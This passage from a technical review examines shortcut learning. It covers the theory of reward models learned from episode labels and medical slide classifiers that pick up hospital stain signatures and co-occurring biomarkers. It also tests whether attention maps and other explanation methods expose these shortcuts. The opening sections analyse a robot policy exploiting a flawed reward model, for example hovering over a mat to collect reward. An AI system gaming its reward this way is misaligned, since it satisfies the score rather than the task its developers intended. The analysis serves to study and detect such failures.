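The same reasoning applies to the cup and the mat. Suppose the arm is at rest in the same position after step 2 in episodes A and B, but has already spent two steps over the mat only in A. If the robot's next action depends only on its current state, some recordings will begin like A and end like B. These recordings will have two mat steps, no holding steps and a label of 0, which rules out "reward the mat".

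The counts can therefore match in every episode only if the states distinguish the different histories, or if whoever controlled the robot followed a plan that the recorded state does not show. The theorem does not apply to recordings made with such a plan. If the states distinguish the histories, an episode with five mat steps and no holding must include a state and action that the recordings lack. C is then infinite, so the bound is vacuous.

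### What the coverage assumption excludes

The guarantee therefore fails for the behaviour that makes the shortcut dangerous. Reinforcement learning may well take a policy beyond the recorded states. Because developers fix the reward model before training the policy, C must be small for every policy that training might produce.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie relax this requirement with pessimism: they judge each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the labels, so only the best policy needs good coverage. If the candidates in the cup example are the weighted averages of the two rules, an episode with five mat steps and no cup gets a pessimistic score of 0, while one with three holding steps and three mat steps gets 3. The robot therefore has no reason to just hover over the mat. But five holding steps away from the mat also get 0, so the robot avoids the shortcut without learning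 that holding the cup is enough.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's result is much less reassuring about reward models for chatbots than about those for robots with compact states. When a chatbot writes an answer, the state is normally all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the recombination that exposes cancelling errors doesn't happen. They acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially worse.

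### Sums and success marks

The theorem also assumes that the label is a sum of step rewards. For this case, Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how many episodes are needed. In the worst case, the number grows with H⁴, where H is the number of steps per episode, compared with H³ for step labels. A task of 100 steps could require roughly 100 times as many episodes. This holds even in a simple chain with two actions and one state per step, so the extra episodes are needed because all the rewards are compressed into one number. Preferences have the same dependence on H, with additional constants that depend on how the judges make comparisons.

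Many labels record whether an episode succeeded instead of summing the rewards from its steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues note that unless the label is assumed to have some structure, such as being a sum, an agent may have to try every possible trajectory to learn what earns the reward. Ren and Xie prove a related result for tasks that succeed only if every step does: the number of episodes needed can grow as 2ᴴ, even when C is no more than 2. If each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong action, a robot that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Almost every label is then "failure", so the robot learns very little from them, whereas step labels would quickly identify the right actions.

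This worst case depends on successes being extremely rare. A collection with many successes can be far more informative. Jia, Fang and colleagues hid the step labels in a set of human-annotated mathematical solutions and trained on whole-solution labels alone. With α at 0.2, their model came close to one trained on all the step labels, although they say the method still lags behind models trained on human step labels. Their proof that the true step labels minimise the loss doesn't conflict with Ren and Xie's result, because they assume unlimited data.

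### Collecting new episodes

New labelled episodes can distinguish between reward rules that fit the old ones equally well. If the robot hovers over the mat for five steps and the episode is labelled 0, "reward the mat" no longer fits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data this way. If a single distribution of states and actions can cover every policy reasonably well, learning from episode labels takes only about H times as much data as learning from step labels, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

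Without that condition, learning from episode labels can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step labels. In one constructed task, which has only two steps and a reward that is a nonlinear function of d features, the number of episodes needed grows roughly with d² under step labels and exponentially in d under episode labels.

They also show that the usual approach of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail however many episodes the agent collects. An agent using the fitted model may keep returning to places where the labels add no information. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the estimates of future reward together, favoring optimistic estimates that still fit the data.

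A similar problem could occur with the cup and the mat. Suppose the reward model gives half a point per step for the cup and half a point for the mat, and the robot can hold the cup over the mat. The robot then scores highest by holding it there for the whole episode. After five steps, the model's prediction and the label are both 5, so more episodes like this never correct the model. The mistake would matter only if someone later moved the mat and the robot had to choose between the mat and the cup.

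## What shortcuts have models learned from slide-level labels in medical imaging?

Misleading cues in medical images can be local artifacts, such as a pen mark or a blurred patch, or signatures that a hospital's stain or scanner leaves across a whole slide. They can also be real biology that often accompanies the feature the model is meant to find. For slides, there is much stronger evidence that models learn hospital signatures and accompanying biology than that they learn local artifacts.

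The metal token that revealed the hospital in chest X-rays is a local artifact. Ink on slides could similarly reveal the presence of a tumour if pathologists tended to circle tumours before scanning. Researchers can easily add local marks to images to test whether attention highlights them.

### Hospital signatures

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data from many hospitals. Hospitals preserve tissue in different ways, apply different amounts of dye and use different scanners.

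Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of this success.

Colour normalisation, a common precaution, adjusts the images so that they appear to share one stain. Models could still identify the hospital after normalisation, with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer and every normalisation method. Normalisation reduced some differences in colour but had little effect on differences in texture.

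The researchers also planted a stain cue on slides from a single hospital. They altered the staining of 23 slides, chosen at random from 69, and trained a network to recognise them, which it did with an AUC of 1.00. Converting the images to greyscale, the most effective normalisation, lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

Training a network to recognise cancer may even make its features better predictors of which institution a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks with the same structure on TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on everyday objects predicted the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from one trained to classify cancers in TCGA predicted it with more than 86%. Some of that gain may come just from training on tissue images.

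A model that can identify a slide's hospital can use it as a shortcut only if the hospital helps to predict the label, which it often does in TCGA. Howard and colleagues found that cancer stage varied between hospitals for all six cancers, and that in breast cancer, so did patients' ancestry and tumours' hormone receptor status.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

A random split puts most hospitals in both the training and the test data, so it doesn't reveal whether a model relies on the hospital cue. To fix this, Howard and colleagues kept all of a hospital's slides together. They divided the hospitals into three groups, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated. They used an optimisation program to choose groups with similar shares of positive cases, and it balanced them perfectly for 32 of the 58 features they tried to predict.

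These are some of the AUCs under the two kinds of split:

| Cancer | Feature to predict | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Genetic ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Colorectal | Genetic ancestry | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Colorectal | Mucinous tumour type | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Colorectal | RNF43 mutation | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Lung (adenocarcinoma) | ALK gene fusion | 0.637 | 0.417 |

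When the hospitals were mixed, the models could predict 56 of the features. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC for 51 of these, and the models could no longer detect 20. They still did well on most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade (how abnormal the cancer cells look).

More direct evidence came from the University of Chicago, where, unlike at the other hospitals, most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Models trained on some of its slides misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often than models trained on none of them. This is consistent with the models having learned to associate the hospital's staining with African ancestry, although the test included only three patients of European ancestry.

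With this split, a model can still learn the signatures of its training hospitals, but they no longer raise its test score, so a lower score can reveal the shortcut. The score could also drop because the new hospitals treat different patients, or by chance, since some of the mutations were rare. Chance may also explain AUCs below 0.5, as for the ALK fusion, though a hospital cue whose correlation with the mutation reversed in the new hospitals would have the same effect.

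Developers of robot reward models can apply the same remedy by holding out all the data from some laboratories. Chen's test of RoboJev on outside laboratories and robots came close to this.

### Do newer models still carry the signatures?

Many slide classifiers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on a huge number of tissue images, mostly without labels. The network turns each tile of a slide into a list of numbers, and developers train only a small attention model on those lists.

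De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 tiles from five cancers and five medical centres. For every tile, they found the 50 tiles that the model represented most similarly, and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

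Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

The researchers then examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours. If the medical centre made no difference, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the tile. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

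Larger tests have shown the same problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a version of the index where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Combining colour normalisation with a statistical correction of the models' outputs didn't eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

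A foundation model can encode which hospital a slide came from without the final classifier using that information. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers trained on slide labels do use it. With slides from two hospitals, they varied how closely the hospital matched the diagnosis in the training data, from no association to a complete match. They kept the number of training slides the same, and the hospital never predicted the diagnosis in the test data. A fall in test accuracy therefore indicates that the classifier had relied on the hospital.

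Accuracy generally fell as the association grew, across six foundation models and four datasets, but how far it fell depended heavily on the foundation model. On breast cancer slides, attention pooling with CONCH averaged 88.8% accuracy over the five levels of association, compared with 61.7% with KAIKO. These averages reflect general accuracy as well as resistance to the shortcut, but CONCH remained notably accurate even when the association was strong.

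When hospital and disease match completely in the training data, the labels can't separate them, so a model is more likely to learn whichever cue is more prominent. CONCH and KEEP, the two models trained on images paired with text, had the least prominent hospital signatures.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard method for removing differences between hospitals. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, pooling method and dataset. It raised the score in nine of 12 combinations on the lymph-node slides of CAMELYON16 but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast cancer, perhaps because it removed useful information about the disease.

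*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports more encouraging results from tests on soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models, including Virchow and TITAN, coped well with these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. But a model that tolerates a new stain can still learn a stain as a shortcut if that stain predicts the label in the training data.

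### Biology that accompanies the target

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines a shortcut that comes from the disease itself. Biomarkers are molecular features of a tumour, such as mutations, that can guide treatment. Laboratories normally test for them directly, but many researchers have trained models to predict them from ordinary slides, which is faster and cheaper.

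The study covers 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers first measured which biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude each other. They then tested the models within groups of patients who shared a related feature, such as the same tumour grade, a similar number of mutations or the same status on another biomarker. A model that had learned only the effects of its target biomarker should do about equally well in every group.

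Accuracy often fell substantially within the groups. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains detailed figures for TP53, a gene that is often mutated in cancer. The models in this table learned from endometrial cancer slides in TCGA, and the researchers also tested them on a separate collection, CPTAC. The numbers are AUCs:

| Model | TCGA, all cases | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all cases | CPTAC, high grade only |
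|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

In breast cancer, the AUC for TP53 was 0.84 across all grades but about 0.73 when the researchers trained and tested a separate model for each grade. Among white patients, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in the lowest grade, so racial differences between the groups can't explain the drop. But training within a single grade leaves fewer examples, which could explain part of it.

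A lower AUC within one grade doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. If TP53 mutations help to make a tumour high-grade, its high-grade appearance is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade would remove some legitimate evidence of the mutation.

Dawood and colleagues' results on the second collection, CPTAC, are more worrying because grade and TP53 mutations were related differently there. Another of their models had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in TCGA but only 0.36 on those in CPTAC. They attribute the fall to the changed relationship with grade, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because all the tumours compared were high-grade. Finer differences within the grade, other biomarkers or slide preparation may also have contributed.

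### Predicting BRAF through microsatellite instability

The clearest example is in colorectal cancer, where mutations in the BRAF gene often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict a BRAF mutation by recognising the appearance of MSI. When Dawood and colleagues separated patients by MSI status, the AUC for BRAF fell substantially. The AUC for MSI also fell when they separated patients by BRAF status.

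The confusion matters because the two biomarkers call for different drugs. MSI suggests that immunotherapy may work, while a particular BRAF mutation, V600E, makes the tumour a target for BRAF inhibitors. A model could have a high overall AUC and still lead doctors to the wrong treatment for patients who have only one of the biomarkers.

Separating hospitals between the training and test data would not reveal this shortcut, because BRAF mutations and MSI occur together in patients at many hospitals. Both biomarkers remained detectable when Howard and colleagues split the data this way, which is good evidence against a hospital shortcut but doesn't show whether the model can distinguish BRAF mutations from MSI. Finding out requires testing on subgroups, with enough patients who have one biomarker but not the other.

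Dawood and colleagues originally used CLAM, an attention-based model, and a model that treats the slide as a graph. When a journal reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to these models, the team added models built on TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides with pathology reports, and found the same pattern. Training one model to predict several biomarkers at once did not solve the problem either.

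Joint training can still raise overall performance. In the multicentre study *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, a model that predicted many biomarkers together outperformed single-target models for some of them. Overall scores can't show whether such a model separates the biomarkers better or makes better use of their co-occurrence.

The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80% and grade about 75%. The press release calls these figures accuracy, but they are probably AUCs, the measure the study uses. If so, guessing would score 50%, and grade alone provides about 25 of the 30 points by which the models beat guessing.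 This suggests that the models add only modestly to what a pathologist already knows, though it doesn't prove that they rely on grade.

### Models that ignore how tiles are arranged

A model can also predict well from the kinds of tissue on a slide while making little use of their arrangement. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, call this spatial blindness. They tested for it by shuffling the tiles' positions while keeping every tile's features. The predictions of several well-known models barely changed, even on tasks where pathologists use the arrangement of the tissue.

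A later paper, *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), interprets this test more cautiously. Basic attention pooling never receives the positions, so shuffling them can't affect its output. The result follows from the model's design and isn't evidence that the model failed to learn. A fairer test uses models that do receive the positions and rebuilds their inputs after the shuffle.

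The test used PANDA, a set of prostate slides whose grade depends partly on the shape and arrangement of glands. Complete shuffling lowered the AUC of two spatial models by only 0.007 and 0.015, while the AUC of the paper's own model, ResTopoMIL, fell by 0.037. The first part of ResTopoMIL learns to predict from the mix of tissue and is then frozen, and a second part learns to correct the first part's errors using each tile's neighbours.

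Li and Su argue that models learn the mix of tissue first, which leaves little error to train the spatial part. The training signal for the spatial part is proportional to the remaining error. If the predicted probability for a positive slide rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, and the signal becomes ten times weaker, other things being equal.

A controlled experiment with bags of handwritten digits supports the training method better than it supports this explanation. Every bag contained 45 even digits and one each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The five odd digits were close together in positive bags and scattered in negative ones. Attention pooling, which had no access to the positions, scored an AUC of 0.505. ResTopoMIL scored 0.684 when both parts trained together and 0.987 when they trained in stages. But the mix of digits didn't predict the label, so an easy rule based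 on the mix can't have held back joint training.

The mix of tissue in a slide is often legitimate evidence for the label, and on PANDA it alone gave an AUC of 0.903. It becomes a shortcut when the label depends on how the tissue is arranged and the mix no longer correlates with that arrangement.

Reward models could have a similar weakness with the order of steps. In Early and colleagues' Key task, reaching the treasure before the key earns nothing. If the agent visited the key first in almost every recorded episode, a model could predict the return from the places visited alone, without learning that order matters. This is an inference, since neither paper on spatial blindness tested reward models. Developers could check by comparing a model's scores on realistic episodes that contain the same steps in different orders. Random shuffling would be less informative because it can produce impossible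 episodes, and the scores may change just because those episodes look strange.

### Would labels on tiles remove these shortcuts?

Tile labels should help most with local artifacts. If ink extends beyond a tumour, some inky tiles contain no cancer, and their labels would be evidence against predicting cancer from ink, just as step labels are evidence against using the mat as a cue.

Tile-level labels would help less with hospital signatures, such as differences in stain, because these affect every tile. When a slide contains both cancerous and healthy tiles, a model can't use the stain to tell them apart. But if one hospital sends a higher proportion of cancerous tissue, its stain still predicts the tile labels across the whole dataset.

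De Jong and colleagues classified individual tiles and still traced many errors to the medical centre. But each tile inherited the cancer type of its whole slide, so this did not test real tile labels. Foundation models carry hospital signatures before anyone trains a classifier on slide labels, which is a better reason to doubt that coarse labels are the main cause. Slide labels can still encourage a classifier to use those signatures.

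Tile labels may not help separate biomarkers that occur together. If the same cancer cells have both a BRAF mutation and MSI, every tile that is positive for one is also positive for the other. Step labels couldn't separate the cup and the lamp on the gripper for the same reason. Dawood and colleagues studied only slide-level labels, so they could not measure how much finer labels would help. They warn that collecting patients with every relevant combination of biomarkers would be difficult.

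A laboratory's lighting is present throughout an episode, just as a hospital's stain is present throughout a slide, so step labels would do little to stop a reward model from relying on the lighting.

### Can a confounded model still be useful?

Dawood and colleagues consider these models potentially useful for triage (deciding whom to test first) but unsuitable as replacements for molecular tests. A model that predicts BRAF mutations through MSI can still find a group of patients in which those mutations are unusually common, and a laboratory test can then rule out its false positives.

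*The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes a promising model, built by Campanella and colleagues, that predicts EGFR mutations from lung cancer slides. They ran it alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment, and it achieved an AUC of 0.890. Using it could have reduced the need for rapid molecular tests by up to 43% while maintaining the usual diagnostic standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer* similarly recommends using predictions of mutational burden to prioritise genomic tests, despite confounding by tumour type and grade.

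Triage is safer than replacing the test, but confounding can still cause harm. A hospital that skips the laboratory test for patients with low scores will tend to miss those who have the mutation without the features that usually occur with it. Dawood and colleagues therefore say that a triage model must also perform consistently across grades and levels of mutation.

A reward model that flags robot failures for a person to review has a similar safeguard, at least for the episodes it flags. Reinforcement learning usually lacks it, because the policy trains directly on the model's scores and nobody checks each one.

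## Have attention maps caught these shortcuts in pathology?

Attention maps have revealed some shortcuts, mostly visible marks that experimenters added to some of a slide's tiles. In one model, they also highlighted tumours even though the predictions did not depend on the tumours at all. A tile's effect on the prediction depends on what the tile contains and how the final classifier uses it, as well as on its attention weight.

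### Planted text, blur and pen marks

The best evidence for attention maps comes from Albuquerque and colleagues, who planted cues in slides from CAMELYON16, a set of 399 lymph-node slides. The three cues were a blur, a red line like a pen mark, and the words "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. They added the cues only to slides with cancer, so each cue predicted the label.

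In the tile-based design, the researchers marked tiles on every cancerous slide and varied the share of tiles marked. In the slide-based design, they varied the share of cancerous slides with marks and marked about half the tiles on each of those slides. They first checked that the models used the marks by measuring AUC on test slides with the same kind of marks. With a few minor exceptions, AUC rose as the marks became more common. It generally rose less in the slide-based design, which suggests that a few marks on every slide mislead a model more easily than many marks on some slides.

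To test the attention maps, they ran each test slide through the model with and without the cue. They kept only the slides where the cue changed the predicted class, and calculated two measures.

Confounder robustness is the share of these slides on which marked tiles are over-represented among the 20% of tiles with the highest attention weights. This criterion is lenient. If 300 of a slide's 1,000 tiles are marked, the top 200 would include about 60 of them by chance, and the slide counts as a success if they include at least 61. The measure also can't be used for a cue that covers the whole slide, because marked tiles can't be over-represented when every tile is marked.

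Normalised cross-correlation compares a slide's attention weights with and without the cue. It is 1 if the pattern of weights stays the same and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. If a model relied entirely on the cue and its attention map showed this perfectly, confounder robustness would be 1 and the cross-correlation would be 0.

Both measures changed as expected when the marks became more common, so attention shifted towards the marked tiles. How well this worked depended on the cue. When only a small share of slides had the cue, confounder robustness rose much more for the text than for the blur or the pen marks. Blur changed the attention pattern a great deal, perhaps because the model could extract little from blurred tiles and weighted them erratically. A large change in the map therefore doesn't always mean that the map highlights the cue.

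The selection of slides limits what the experiment can show. When a known local cue changes a prediction, attention often moves towards it, but a developer inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't know what the cue is or which slides it has affected. The experiment also doesn't measure how often attention highlights something that has no effect on the prediction, or how often a map looks reassuring even though the model is using a shortcut.

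Albuquerque and colleagues also tried a natural feature, variation in the size of cell nuclei, which is greater in slides with cancer. They weakened this signal by removing tiles with large nuclei from the cancerous slides, and the AUC fell more than when they removed the same number of tiles at random. But their attention measures work only with a fixed set of tiles, so they couldn't test whether the maps highlighted this feature.

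### Removing the tumour

Removing a piece of tissue is a more direct way to test whether a model depends on it. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo, 2024) introduced a set of tools for this called HIPPO. Attention pooling accepts any number of tiles in any order, so HIPPO can delete tiles from a slide, or copy in tiles from another, and run the model again.

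Researchers trained attention models on CAMELYON16 using features from five pathology foundation models. The best model built on UNI, one of the five, classified all 129 test slides correctly. The researchers then deleted every tile that overlapped a pathologist's tumour outline from the 49 cancerous slides. The UNI model should then have classified all 49 as healthy, but it did so for only 73%. Among slides that originally had large tumours, the figure was 59%. Models built on three of the other foundation models were less accurate on the original slides but classified 86% to 92% of the edited ones as healthy.

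The UNI model was apparently using tissue near the tumour. When the researchers also removed a band of tissue about a millimetre wide around each tumour, the share of cancerous slides that the model called healthy rose from 73% to 88%. They then copied bands of this width, without the tumour, into the 80 healthy slides. Bands from 10 of the 49 cancerous slides led the model, on average, to predict cancer.

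Pathologists could have left some tumour cells just outside their outlines, but bands that started a quarter of a millimetre further out still produced positive predictions for 7 of the 49 slides. Tumours can change the tissue around them, so this tissue may be legitimate evidence that a slide contains cancer. It becomes a shortcut if similar tissue occurs without cancer, for example after an injury. Either way, the perfect test score didn't reveal that the model depended on this tissue, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues argue that attention maps alone could not have revealed it.

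They also studied models that predict how long patients with melanoma or breast cancer will survive. For each slide, they removed the 1% of tiles with the highest attention and recorded how the predicted risk changed. Removing these tiles raised the predicted risk in 30 of 67 high-risk melanoma slides and 102 of 256 high-risk breast cancer slides. One would expect the risk to fall, because the tiles with the highest attention should be the reason a slide is rated high-risk.

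HIPPO's own search, which picks the tiles whose removal has the largest effect, always found tiles that increased the risk. The comparison favors this search because it selects tiles by the same kind of effect that the researchers then measured. The result for attention doesn't depend on that advantage.

Attention maps can still suggest what to test. One model missed the cancer on a slide, and the map showed high attention on fat and little on the tumour. When the researchers deleted the fat, the model detected the cancer. This established that the fat had been pushing the prediction towards "healthy", which the map alone could not show. When they copied the fat into the 48 other cancerous slides, each of the five models missed between one and five cancers that it had previously detected.

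*Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* followed the same order. It used attention maps only as a preliminary, qualitative tool, then removed tissue to test whether high-risk predictions depended on the tumour. The study located tumours from pen marks on the glass slides, which could become a shortcut themselves if they stayed visible to the model.

### A large weight can have a small effect

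A small example shows how attention and influence come apart. Suppose that the final classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the slide's average by a constant and adds up the results. Each tile k then has a value vₖ, which is the score the classifier would give to that tile alone. The slide's score is the weighted average of these values:

score = Σₖ aₖ vₖ

Here are three tiles, where a positive score favours cancer:

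| Tile | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | 0.21 |

An attention map would show A as the brightest tile and B as the dimmest, although B contributes five times as much as A. C would look fairly important, but the map would not show that it counts against cancer. Tissue that merely resembles cancer can get a high weight because the model uses it as evidence that the slide is benign.

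A tile's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If we remove A, the weights of B and C grow to 0.25 and 0.75, so that they again sum to 1, and the score becomes 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Removing A raises the score even though A's contribution was positive, because A's value was below the slide's average of 0.21.

Some of the surprising results on high-risk slides may have the same explanation. A highly weighted tile could indicate a fairly high risk, but less than the rest of the slide, so removing it would raise the prediction. It would be misleading to call such a tile evidence of low risk, but the attention map would also mislead readers into taking it as the main reason for the high prediction.

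With more than two classes, an attention map also can't show which type of cancer a tile supports, because it has only one weight per tile.

### A comparison of six kinds of map

In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared attention with five other ways to score tiles. They tested 60 settings, combining ten datasets, two foundation models and three ways of combining tiles: attention pooling, a transformer, and Mamba, a network that processes the tiles as a sequence. In four datasets the model classified slides, for example by whether they contained cancer or a TP53 mutation. In two it predicted a number, such as the activity of a gene, and in four it predicted survival.

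Three of the methods did well:

- Single-tile perturbation gives the model a "slide" that contains only one tile, and uses the prediction as that tile's score. In the example above, this gives the values 0.1, 3 and −0.5.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed, keeping the total the same. For the linear example, this gives the contributions 0.06, 0.30 and −0.15.
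- Integrated gradients scales all the tiles' features up from zero to their actual values. Along the way, it measures how much the output responds to a small change in each feature. It averages these responses, multiplies each average by the feature's actual value, and adds up the results for each tile.

The other two methods were simpler calculations from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

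To test a map, the researchers removed a slide's tiles 1% at a time, starting with those that the map scored highest, and recorded the prediction after each step. They then repeated this starting with the lowest-scored tiles. If the map reflects the model's behaviour, the prediction should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. Their measure is the gap between the two:

gain = average prediction (lowest-scored removed first) − average prediction (highest-scored removed first)

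If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the gain is 0.6. A random ordering should give a gain of about 0.

They ranked the six methods and a random ordering on every slide, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Single-tile perturbation had an average rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention maps were often hardly better than a random ordering.

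The linear example helps explain why single-tile perturbation did so well with attention pooling. Removing a tile lowers the score only if the tile's value is above the slide's current average, and single-tile perturbation measures that value, so the removal test favors this method. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also tested whether the maps contained real biological information, using measurements that didn't depend on removing tiles. They took four breast cancer slides with gene activity measured at many points in the tissue, trained models to predict a gene's total activity in a region, and compared the maps with the local measurements. Attention again matched less well than the other three methods, though four slides is a small sample.

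An earlier paper from the same group contains figures for individual tasks. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, adapted relevance propagation to slide models and tested it by removing the highest-scored tiles first. This table has the average prediction during the removal for models with attention pooling, so lower numbers are better:

| Task | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | Single tile | Relevance propagation |
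|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention was nearly as good as single-tile perturbation for detecting cancer in lymph nodes, but barely better than random for detecting human papillomavirus (HPV). In the larger benchmark, attention was significantly worse than integrated gradients except in two settings, both on the lymph-node dataset CAMELYON16. Albuquerque and colleagues' encouraging results came from the same dataset, where the evidence for cancer is often confined to a small area. These results may not carry over to predicting mutations or survival, where confounding is harder to recognise.

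None of the better methods is reliable everywhere. In the 2024 experiments, integrated gradients did no better than random with a transformer on three of the four tasks. Single-tile perturbation gives the model one tile at a time, so it ignores context. On one head and neck slide that a transformer wrongly classified as HPV-negative, it scored every tile between 0.95 and 0.97 in favour of HPV, although the prediction for the whole slide was close to 0. On the same slide, relevance propagation showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. In the 2026 benchmark, relevance propagation was the best method for transformers, and single-tile perturbation was the best for the other two designs.

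### Models whose contributions add up exactly

Instead of explaining a model afterwards, developers can choose a design in which every tile's contribution is explicit. Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL* (2022), did this by changing the order of two operations. Let ψ be the final classifier, usually a small neural network. Ordinary attention pooling adds up the weighted tiles and then applies the classifier:

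score = ψ( Σₖ aₖ hₖ )

The additive version applies the classifier to each weighted tile and then adds up the results:

score = Σₖ ψ( aₖ hₖ )

The two are the same with a linear classifier, which is why the contributions in the three-tile example added up. They differ with a nonlinear classifier, and only the additive version divides the score exactly among the tiles. It gives each tile a separate contribution for every class, positive if the tile supports that class and negative if it counts against it.

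Javed and colleagues found that the additive model lost little or no accuracy compared with ordinary attention pooling. Its AUC was higher on CAMELYON16 (0.846 versus 0.750) and nearly equal on lung cancer (0.941 versus 0.946) and kidney cancer (0.983 versus 0.978). Javed and colleagues suggest that the simpler design reduces overfitting, which is plausible for datasets of about a thousand slides or fewer.

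The contributions also matched a pathologist's tumour outlines somewhat better than the same model's attention weights did. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a map picks out the right tiles, was 0.42 for the contributions and 0.36 for attention. This agreement is useful to a pathologist, but it doesn't test whether a map shows what the model relies on. If a model relies on the wrong tissue, an accurate map should disagree with the pathologist's outlines.

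The contributions were more informative when a model failed. One model classified a healthy lymph node as cancerous, and the attention map did not show why. The additive map showed that the positive evidence came from germinal centres, which are normal structures where immune cells multiply. The same pattern appeared in several other slides. In another case, a model mistook one type of kidney cancer for another. Attention was high on a piece of adrenal gland, and the additive map showed that the model had counted this tissue as evidence for the wrong type.

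The additive design can't model most interactions between tiles. Each tile's contribution depends on its own features and its weight, so the classifier can't use evidence that appears only when two tiles are considered together. Javed and colleagues acknowledge this limit but found no practical example of it in their datasets.

Hense and colleagues constructed a task with bags of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 mattered only if there was also a 1 or a 3. The additive model had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for ordinary attention pooling and 0.92 for a transformer. In an easier task, which compared how many different "positive" and "negative" digits a bag contained, the additive model had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 for the other two, respectively. If a diagnosis depends on a combination of tissues,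 an additive model may be easier to explain but less accurate.

Even exact contributions don't predict the effect of removing a tile. The additive model's attention weights also sum to 1, so removing one tile changes the weights of all the others, as it did with tile A.

### Local cues

Any of these maps has the best chance of exposing a shortcut when the cue occupies a few tiles that are separate from the disease, like a pen mark in the margin or the fat that hid a tumour. The suspicious area then looks different from the expected one, so a person can notice it and test it.

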